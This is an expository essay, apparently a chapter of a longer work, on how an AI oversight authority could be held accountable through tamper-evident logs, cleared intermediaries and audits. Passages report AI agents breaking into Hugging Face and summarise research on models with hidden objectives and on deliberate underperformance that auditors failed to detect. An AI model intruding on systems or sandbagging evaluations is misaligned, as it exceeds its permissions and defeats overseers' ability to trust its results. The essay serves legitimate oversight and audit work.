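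One of these, well known among engineers, happened in 2021, when a single flipped bit made a log called Yeti 2022 unusable. Repairing it would have meant finding an entry to match the damaged hash, which a hash function is supposed to make impossible. Website owners and visitors noticed nothing, because certificates carry timestamps from more than one log. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) argued that the failure was no cause for alarm.

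Oversight bodies could copy this arrangement by sending every commitment to two logs run by different operators. They should also expect accidents, and they need a way to tell the public that a log has broken without seeming to cover something up. The second log makes their explanation easier to believe.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, had also found the original design expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) put the nonprofit's annual cloud bill at close to seven figures. Each log was stored in a large database, and so many monitors tried to read all of it that they sometimes overloaded it. Operators also failed to add entries within 24 hours, as they had promised to do.

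The engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a replacement in 2023. In his "static" design, the operator stores the tree as ordinary files of up to 256 items each, which are cheap to copy and serve. The operator also adds each entry before returning its timestamp, rather than promising to add it later. The first such log costs about $10,000 a year to run, according to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs at the end of November 2025 and scheduled them to close in February 2026.

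Adoption elsewhere was slower. Valsorda found in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* that Let's Encrypt began to prefer static logs on 27 March 2026, but other issuers still mostly used logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. An AI model wrote the dashboard, and Valsorda had not read its code. Logs with the old design continued to have problems. Stradling (2026) told other operators in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair* that the index of one became corrupted twice in April 2026.

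Logs that use the static design can fail too. Cloudflare withdrew a new set of them in July 2025 after files were found to be missing (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). Cloudflare credited the Chrome team with the discovery, but Joe DeBlasio, a member of that team, replied that it was made by Andrew Ayer, who also counted the 23 failures. A few attentive people seem to do much of the monitoring.

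Cloudflare says its Nimbus2026 log holds 5.5 billion entries and grows by about 610,000 an hour. Even in a log this large, an inclusion proof contains at most 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

### Split views and witnesses

The most important failure for an oversight body is the split view, in which the authority shows different versions of its log to different audiences. For example, it might show the legislature a log with a threshold of 60 and a favoured developer one with a threshold of 70. Each version has a valid root and passes every consistency proof, because each audience compares the log only with earlier copies of the same version.

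Laurie and colleagues admit that their proofs do not prevent this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. In 2016 it emerged that the Spanish issuer Izenpe had done it by accident, by using the same key to sign its real log and a different test log. Izenpe eventually lost its place as a log operator.

Users could defend themselves by comparing what they have seen, but on the web this would expose their browsing. A browser that asks a log whether it contains a particular certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), Google runs a monitor that collects timestamps from Chrome users who have opted in and checks that the logs contain the corresponding certificates. This helps, but it is limited to one company's monitor and relies on volunteers.

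A more general answer is to use witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last root they saw. When the operator produces a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof, checks it, and adds its signature. Users accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it, a number that the specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures* calls a quorum.

A larger quorum makes it harder for the operator to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted. If there are *n* witnesses and a root needs *q* signatures, any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* witnesses. All of those shared witnesses would have to cheat, because an honest one would sign only one version. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, the overlap may be a single witness, so one corrupt witness could be enough. With a quorum of four, the overlap is at least three, so the operator would have to corrupt three of the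 five, but the log stops if two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses suit an oversight body well because they see only hashes and need no clearance. The example authority could ask the national audit office, a university, a newspaper, a foreign testing institute and an opposition party's research office to act as witnesses. Ideally, they would not trust one another.

Witnessing is less mature than the logs. Sigsum, a small log system, has witnessing built in, and transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* sets out a plan for a global network. But some of the available witnesses are for testing only. Google tells users not to rely on its development witnesses for any purpose, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of bugs. Chrome's certificate policy requires timestamps from two operators but does not mention witnesses.

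### A log for the example authority

The authority can log a salted commitment to each document when it creates the document. The label and date of each entry are public, and the document's content is secret.

| Entry | When the authority logs it | Who can have it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Before using it on any model | Auditor at any time; public once the test is retired |
| Threshold | Before the first submission it applies to | Auditor at any time; public after a fixed number of years |
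| Submission | When the developer hands over the model | The developer and the auditor |
| Result | When testing ends, before senior officials see it | Auditor |
| Decision | Before it takes effect | The developer and the auditor; public on a set date |

With one benchmark version and one threshold, the 40 models produce 122 entries in a year. Nimbus2026 takes in more than that every second. The whole record would fit in one file of a static log, and an inclusion proof would need at most seven hashes. The resources needed for the log itself are therefore not a good reason to go without one.

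Suppose a model scores 64 against a threshold of 60, and in May an official who wants it released raises the threshold to 65. The January commitment fixed the threshold at 60, so the official has to log a new commitment. The public can see from its label that the authority changed the threshold in May. An auditor who opens the entries can see that the change came after the result and let the model through.

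The official could try to get round this by delaying the result's entry until the new threshold was in the log. The log shows when the authority recorded something, which may be later than when it found out. The delay doesn't help if the authority must judge every model by the threshold that was in the log when the developer submitted the model. The developer gets a signed receipt on submission, so the authority cannot quietly change the submission date on its own.

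The log does nothing about a model that the authority and its developer agree to keep out of it, and the input problem remains.

The authority's log would also have fewer useful monitors than a log of web certificates. In a message about adding a log to another system, Valsorda describes a log as a way for its operator to "stake their reputation to borrow time" while others check the entries. This works if someone who can recognise a false entry, such as the website's owner in the case of certificates, eventually reads it. Outsiders would see labels, dates and random-looking codes in the authority's log. They could check that nothing had disappeared, but only the developers and the auditor could check the contents of the entries.

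The auditor should receive each document and its salt on the day the authority logs them. Otherwise the authority could lose the salt, making the commitment impossible to open. MIT researchers have proposed a similar public ledger for secret court surveillance orders.

### Logs for statements and software

The authority could use an existing format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has generalised the idea under the name SCITT ("Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust"). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for logging signed statements about any product. An issuer signs a statement, for example that a piece of software passed a security review. A log service checks that the statement meets its rules for entry, adds it,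 and returns a receipt. Anyone who later gets the statement and the receipt can check them without contacting the log.

This fits an oversight body better than Certificate Transparency does, because a statement can contain the hash of a secret document instead of the document. For example, the statement "The authority tested this exact model with this exact benchmark" could identify the model and the benchmark by their hashes. The service confirms who made the statement and that it is in the log, but not that it is true. The architecture is now a published standard, RFC 9943. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), the companion specification for how programs interact with such a log, was still a draft in May 2026.

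Apple uses an append-only log to control which software can handle user data in Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software for each release and records its hash in the log. An iPhone sends data to a server only if the server shows through attestation, a signed statement of the code it is running, that its software is in the log. Researchers can also download the software and look for flaws. An oversight body could publish and log its scoring program in the same way, but it could hardly publish its test questions.

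### Who refuses an unlogged decision

Certificate Transparency and Apple's system both depend on a machine that automatically rejects anything unlogged. Chrome, for example, rejects a certificate if its issuer has not logged it. For years this was the main thing that made issuers use the logs. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires issuers to log a preliminary certificate before issuing the real one, but only from 15 June 2026, eight years after the browser started rejecting unlogged certificates.

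Government decisions have no comparable check. If an official approves a model by telephone and never logs the approval, the developer can release the model the same afternoon. Without some substitute for the browser, the log would record only the decisions that officials were willing to have examined.

The most direct substitute is a law under which an unlogged decision has no legal effect. Such a law has partial precedents. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, if an agency fails to publish a rule in the Federal Register as required, it generally cannot enforce that rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter bars states from invoking an unregistered treaty before any UN body, although the treaty still binds them.

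These rules depend on someone having a reason to invoke them. A developer whose model the authority had delayed would certainly point out that the delay was missing from the log, but nobody at the company would complain about an unlogged approval. The law would therefore have to bar developers from releasing a dangerous model without a logged approval, which amounts to requiring a licence. This would not work under the voluntary American framework, because an approval there would have no legal effect whether or not it was logged.

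Cloud companies could instead refuse to host a covered model, and government departments could refuse to buy one, unless the developer produced a receipt from the log. Software could make both checks automatically. This would be closer to what browsers do and would not need a licensing law, but it would not affect open-weight models that people run on their own machines. It would also give a few cloud companies the kind of power that browser makers have now.

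A milder option is for the legislature to count only logged tests when it sets the authority's budget, which would give the authority a reason to log its work. This seems the easiest option to introduce, and it would discourage careless omissions, but an official doing a favour for one developer would probably accept a slightly lower count.

Any of these rules needs an exception for emergencies. If testers find that a model can help someone build a weapon, a broken log should not prevent the authority from delaying the model. Chrome also makes an exception, and stops enforcing its logging requirement if its list of approved logs is more than 70 days out of date. The authority could have 24 hours to log an urgent delay, but approvals would have to wait until the log was working again because they are harder to undo.

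### What dates and numbers give away

Logs leak information even when the contents of every entry are secret. *SoK* notes that attackers read web certificate logs to find new sites that may be badly protected. Competitors would learn from a submission entry in the authority's log that someone had a new model ready for testing.

The gaps between entries could reveal more. Suppose the authority normally logs a decision the day after a result, but takes three weeks over each of the six models that exceed the threshold. Anyone could count the six long gaps, compare their dates with model release dates, and make a fair guess at which developers were involved.

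Logging in batches would hide most of this. The authority could remove the labels and publish exactly ten entries every Friday, filling any spare places with commitments to blank documents. It would wait the same number of weeks before logging each decision, whatever the result. The log would grow to 520 entries a year, and an inclusion proof would need at most ten hashes.

Batches make the record less precise, because the authority could arrange the entries within a week in any order. The rule about thresholds would have to change slightly so that each model faced the threshold logged before the week of its submission. The public would also lose the ability to count threshold entries. The authority would claim that 398 of the 520 entries were blanks, but these could include commitments to thresholds of 50 and 70 that it could open later if convenient. The auditor would therefore have to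 open every supposed blank and confirm that it was empty.

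## Letting cleared outsiders see the secrets

A log can prove that the example authority's file on a delayed model hasn't changed since May, but somebody still has to read the file and decide whether the reasons in it were good. That is the job of a cleared intermediary, an outside person or organisation allowed to see the oversight body's secrets and report on them.

The main argument for using people is that only people can assess judgement. Software can count the scores above a threshold, but it can't assess whether the threshold is sensible or whether a tester gave up too soon. Some relevant information may also not be recorded in any file. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Outsiders learn about norms mostly by talking to staff.

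Governments have used cleared intermediaries to watch their spies for decades, with mixed results.

### Four models from intelligence oversight

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the US government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists, usually after hearing only the government's side. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 requires its judges to keep a list of at least five outsiders who are eligible for clearance. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, a judge must appoint one of them as an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. In 2018 these outsiders helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans lacked the record-keeping the law required. An appeals court agreed the next year.

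Routine applications rarely get an amicus. No amicus took part when the FBI obtained four successive orders in 2016 and 2017 to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The court appointed an amicus only after these findings, to assess the FBI's promised reforms (Misc. 19-02).

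In Britain, special advocates are barristers with security clearance who represent the interests of people excluded from closed hearings. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil claims. Once advocates have read the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the person it concerns. If the evidence puts that person at a meeting in Leeds, the advocate can't simply ask where they were that day. The House of Lords eased this problem in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* ([2009] UKHL 28) by ruling that the government must tell terrorism suspects under control orders enough about the allegations for them to give their advocates useful instructions.

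Special advocates do sometimes catch mistakes. In 2006, an advocate who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the government's secret evidence about a false passport in one case contradicted its secret evidence in the other.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine British parliamentarians, reported in 2007 that it had found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they might face torture. In 2018, after gaining stronger legal powers and reviewing about 40,000 original documents, it found 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations. It told the public that it had ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers involved.

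The five-member US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014, it reported finding no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Three of the five members also concluded that the programme had no sound legal basis. The following year, Congress passed an act that ended the bulk collection and created the surveillance court's amici, both changes the board had called for.

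| Intermediary | Who selects it | What it sees | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court amici | The court's judges | Material the court considers relevant | Court opinions, after declassification |
| Special advocates | The Attorney General or another government law officer | The government's secret evidence in one case | The open part of the judgment |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates, Parliament appoints | Agency material, unless a minister vetoes it | Reports that the prime minister can redact |
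| Privacy board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Relevant records of any executive agency | Unclassified reports |

### Selection and clearance

Ideally, a body would have no say in who checks it, but most governments keep some influence over the choice. In England and Wales, for example, the Attorney General appoints special advocates and is also the government's chief legal adviser.

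Influence over appointments doesn't guarantee a friendly intermediary. The British prime minister nominates the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, but the members choose their own chair. In July 2020 the government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the committee. The members instead elected Julian Lewis, another Conservative, with opposition support. His party expelled him from its parliamentary group the same day, but he kept the chair.

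A government that cannot dismiss an intermediary might still cut off its access to secrets by withdrawing its clearance, which is a less visible form of control. American courts have rarely reviewed the merits of such decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Members of the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee are less exposed to this pressure because their access comes with their appointment.

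### Access and publication

Searching the body's records directly is very different in practice from reading what it hands over. The privacy board has a legal right to agency records, while a special advocate depends heavily on government lawyers to find and disclose whatever undermines the government's case.

A government that controls publication can also delay a report, which can keep voters from reading it before an election even if nothing is deleted. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister on 17 October 2019. He did not clear it before the December election, and the committee then had no members until the following July. The report came out on 21 July 2020.

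### Escalation and removal

Special advocates have the strongest route for complaints, since they argue before a judge who can order the government to disclose evidence or stop relying on it. An amicus who loses in the surveillance court cannot appeal, although the court can refer a legal question to a higher court. The privacy board can only try to persuade. In 2023 a majority of its members recommended requiring a judge's approval for FBI searches for Americans' communications in one large surveillance programme, but Congress renewed the programme in 2024 without that requirement.

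The privacy board was also easy to disable. In January 2025, the Trump administration fired three of its four members, all Democrats, leaving one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Members serve six-year terms and can stay up to a year longer (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the law does not expressly require the president to have a reason to remove them.

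Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), case 25-542 in the federal district court in Washington, Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May and ordered the government to treat them as members. In July the appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended his order while it considered appeal 25-5197. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that in October the court took the appeal off its calendar to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member.

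On 5 December 2025 the same appeals court upheld the firing of officials at two other agencies, whose statutes, unlike the board's, expressly protected them (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025)). The judges relied on the executive power those agencies exercise. The ruling did not decide LeBlanc's case, because a board that mostly writes reports has less of that power, but it was a bad sign for anyone counting on a fixed term. Even a final win for LeBlanc would not undo the months the board spent without a quorum. In the United States, an intermediary that answers to Congress or the courts would probably be safer than one inside the executive branch.

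### Research centres and the classified benchmark

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposed an intermediary for the classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June. The federation objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is equipped to catch errors.

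The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run mainly to do government work, as assessors. The candidates are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a national security centre at MITRE, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the federation considers the extra time and cost manageable. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

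The proposal deals well with the shortage of cleared experts, and the centres would be independent of developers, but they would be much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. A centre that found the benchmark badly designed would be criticising its main customer. If the centres reported only to the agencies, the benchmark might improve, but outsiders would have no more evidence than before. The proposal would be stronger if the centres also reported to a congressional committee and at least published whether they agreed with the NSA.

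### METR at OpenAI

AI companies have gone further than governments in letting outsiders in, and have disclosed more about the terms. The clearest case came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

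The investigators were originally given two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, for a total of six days. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and excluded several others, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

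The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not take data directly from the company's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. METR, however, has argued that outside experts should be able to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

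OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the total eventually reached about 1,300. To check for gaps, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

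An intermediary at the example authority could use this method by drawing 100 documents at random from the authority's backup system and looking for each in the files it had received. If one document in 20 were missing from those files, the sample would include at least one missing document 99.4% of the time. The method depends on the backup being complete. OpenAI supplied both the message board data and the transcripts.

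METR could describe the terms of its engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This statement is useful because readers learn how much the cuts mattered without learning what was cut.

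In a footnote, METR admits that it needs good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, thought that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. That is a fair criticism of the terms of the investigation, but METR disclosed the weaknesses that its critics quoted, and the public learned far more than it would have from OpenAI's account alone.

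### The fight over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working inside two companies at once.

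According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's position in some of the talks seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models need its approval for their reports. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve entire reports, but that it normally removes secret details and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

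Companies have a real interest in keeping some information secret, but a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what they regard as intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a description of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy the model and also help a reader see why it misbehaves.

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Disputes can go up to the Safety and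 Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This is a proper route for complaints, but it ends within OpenAI's own governing structure.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

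Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says it is not getting that access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages. If employees without prior approval contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz takes the sensible view that the pilots are welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but that they fall short of Altman's promise.

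By early December Apollo was complaining in public, with its head of research, Alex Meinke, saying OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said talks were continuing. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the original agreement, which is a good reason to publish the full scope before the work starts.

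### How intermediaries fail, and what outsiders would see

The hardest failure to detect is capture, in which the intermediary comes to depend on the body or to share its outlook. A lack of criticism may mean that the intermediary is captured or that the body is doing well. Outsiders can learn more by asking who pays the intermediary, whether its staff later take jobs at the body, and whether later disclosures contradict its reports. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. This removes one obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators may still want the company to invite them back.

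An honest intermediary can still mislead the public if the body chooses what the intermediary sees. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning against treating a long stay on the premises as proof. A list of refused requests, like the one Transluce has promised, or the kind of sampling METR did would expose this selection. Readers should be suspicious of a report that describes its evidence only as "extensive access".

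Secrecy rules can also silence an intermediary that disagrees. Ian Macdonald, a senior special advocate, resigned in 2004 in protest at the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial. He could explain his objection to the system but could not reveal the evidence he had seen. Short of resigning, an intermediary could issue a standard public statement that the body cannot edit, with boxes for "we agree", "we disagree" and "we could not tell". It could also put a cryptographic commitment to its full report in the log on the day it finishes. If the secrets expire in ten years and the report is released, anyone could check that it is the one the intermediary wrote.

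Few people have both a clearance and the skill to evaluate advanced AI, and many of those who do have worked for the agencies or companies they would examine. Publishing the intermediaries' names and past employers would let outsiders see how small the group is. The usual remedy is to restrict moves between jobs, but this makes the group even smaller. Barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the kind of discovery made by the special advocate with two passport cases.

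It is easy to see when a president fires three board members, but harder to notice when a body gets much the same result by not renewing a contract or by interpreting its scope narrowly. Fixed publication dates help because outsiders can notice that a report is late even if they don't know why.

### A panel for the example authority

The example authority could have a panel of five part-time members, supported by a few technical staff, on these terms:

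| Choice | Term |
|---|---|
| Selection | The legislature picks three members, one of them from the opposition's list; senior judges pick two |
| Clearance | An agency with no role in AI testing vets them; only a judge can withdraw clearance |
| Access | The panel searches the authority's systems itself and interviews staff without managers present |
| Publication | The panel publishes 30 days after sending the authority its report; a judge settles disputed redactions |
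| Escalation | A legislative committee that controls the authority's budget |
| Removal | A two-thirds vote of the legislature, with published reasons |

The panel also needs protection against empty seats. A rule could bar the authority from approving any model above the danger threshold while the panel has fewer than three members. Developers waiting for approval would then have a strong reason to demand new appointments. Like the rule against unlogged approvals, this would work only where developers need the authority's permission.

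In the pattern that cast doubt on the authority's claim to favour no developer, two developers had three dangerous models each, and both delayed models belonged to the first. The authority says it delayed those two because testers got past their safeguards but not those of the other four. Every score matches the log, and the threshold never moved. The panel reads all six files and asks the testers how they worked. It learns that they spent 40 hours attacking the safeguards of each of the first developer's models but 10 hours on each of the second's, because a senior tester had been on leave.

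The panel could report that the authority had tested one developer's safeguards four times as long as another's, that four of the panel's five members still considered both delays justified, and that the authority should retest the other developer's three models. None of this would reveal a test question or a way around a safeguard. The panel should also publish the fifth member's view, which might be that the delays were unfair until the retests were finished.

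## Auditing the overseer's own work

In an audit of the overseer, another body examines the oversight body's work. There are three kinds. An audit of procedure checks whether staff followed the rules. An audit of results, such as the retests the panel asked for, repeats a test to see whether it gives the same answer. An audit of competence tests staff on cases whose answers the auditor already knows.

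A body can pass one kind of audit and fail another. The example authority attacked one developer's safeguards for 40 hours per model and the other's for ten. If the testing manual sets no minimum, an audit of procedure would find nothing wrong. An auditor who repeated the ten-hour test would probably get the same answer, and would have to work for 40 hours to see the problem. An audit of competence might have caught it sooner, if the auditor had given the testers a model with a weakness that takes about 20 hours to find and checked whether they found it.

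### Repeating a test

Outside testers already repeat some of AI developers' own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming a developer's results as one purpose of an outside assessment. An auditor could repeat a government tester's tests in the same way, but would have to allow for results that differ by chance.

A model's answers and scores vary from one run to the next. If its scores average 64 with a standard deviation of 3 points, about one run in eleven would fall below a threshold of 60, so a repeat score of 59 would not show that the authority had cheated. Two honest runs would differ by more than eight points only about one time in 17. An auditor could reasonably ignore smaller gaps and investigate larger ones.

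The auditor also needs the model that the authority tested. Developers often update and withdraw models, so the authority should require them to keep the tested version for a few years. The auditor can hash the stored copy and compare it with the hash in the logged submission.

Repeating a test won't reveal a fault in the test. A second team that writes its own questions about the same skill is more likely to find one, though if the two teams disagree, somebody has to work out which test was wrong. Shared methods make this easier. The UK's AISI reports that a network of government institutes has finished its first best-practice guidance, which it expects to make evaluations more comparable.

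### Planting cases with known answers

In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to leaked results. An inspector reading the checkpoints' paperwork would have been unlikely to discover these failures.

For an AI tester, the planted case would be a model with a hidden flaw or skill. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

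A later experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging. One team trained some models to do worse than they could, and another team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. A little extra training brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the ordinary ones too, which would produce false alarms. The searchers in both experiments also knew that something might be hidden, whereas testers at work would have less reason to suspect it.

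The auditor of the example authority could add five planted models to the 40 that the authority tests in a year. The auditor would first log a commitment to a list of the planted models and their flaws. A cooperative developer would then submit the models as its own, and nobody at the authority would know they were planted. The extra models would increase the testers' work by an eighth.

Five is still a small number, since testers who could detect only 55% of such models would catch all five about one time in twenty. Catching all five is therefore weak evidence of skill, but catching only one would be strong evidence of a problem. The planted models also test only for flaws that the auditor thought of and knew how to build.

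### Drawing a sample that nobody can steer

Repeating a test on an advanced model is expensive, so an auditor will usually check a sample. The authority must not choose the sample, and it should not learn which files are in it while it can still change them.

Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US accounting regulator planned to inspect. Some of the information came from people who had left the regulator to work for KPMG. Its staff then rechecked the paperwork for those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the firm $50 million in 2019.

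An auditor can avoid this by combining the append-only log with a public source of random numbers. One such source is drand, a service run jointly by companies, universities and other organisations. It produces a number only when enough of them contribute, so no single member can choose the result. NIST also publishes a random number every minute, but it would be an awkward choice for auditing its own AI centre. The draw could work like this:

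1. In December the auditor announces that it will check ten decisions, using the first number that drand publishes after noon on 15 January.
2. On 10 January the authority closes the year's log, and the witnesses sign its root.
3. Once the number is out, the auditor joins it to the entry number of each of the 40 decisions, hashes the results, and selects the ten entries with the lowest hashes. Anyone can repeat this step.
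4. The auditor checks those decisions using the documents and salts that it received when the authority logged them.

The authority must close the log before it learns the random number. Otherwise, it could give an embarrassing decision an entry number that the draw would miss. If the authority logs its entries in unlabelled batches, the auditor must also publish, before the draw, a commitment to the list of which entries are decisions.

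A sample from the log cannot include a decision that nobody logged. To find debts that a company has left out of its books, accountants start from suppliers' invoices and look for each one in the accounts. The authority's auditor could similarly take a list of models on the market and look for each one in the log.

### What ten files can reveal

Suppose four of the authority's 40 decisions are flawed, perhaps because testers attacked three models for only ten hours and judged a fourth by an old version of the benchmark. The auditor draws ten decisions at random. The chance that the first is sound is 36 in 40. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 35 in 39, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 30% chance that all ten are sound, so the sample has a 70% chance of including at least one flawed decision.

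| Flawed decisions out of 40 | Sample of 5 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% | over 99% |

Sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose that in one of 40 decisions, an official approved a dangerous model as a favour. A random sample of ten decisions would miss that approval three times out of four. The auditor would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance of including it.

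Even if all ten sampled decisions are sound, the auditor therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that nine of the 40 are flawed. These figures also depend on the auditor recognising every flaw it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the 70% falls to 42%.

If the auditor checked all six models that exceeded the danger threshold and only four of the other 34, it would find any mistake among the six but be less likely to find the gravest kind, which is calling a dangerous model safe. Any model that the authority wrongly called safe is among the 34. If all four flawed decisions were there, the auditor would have a 41% chance of including at least one, compared with 70% if it drew all ten models at random from the 40.

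The authority makes only 40 decisions a year, so its auditor should read every file for breaches of procedure and use the random sample only for repeat tests. The auditor of a body that makes thousands of decisions couldn't read every file.

### The surveillance audit of 2020

After finding the errors in the Carter Page applications, the US Justice Department's inspector general wanted to know whether the case was unusual. His staff picked 29 other surveillance applications, made by eight FBI field offices over five years, that targeted people in the United States or American citizens abroad. For each one, the FBI was supposed to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement.

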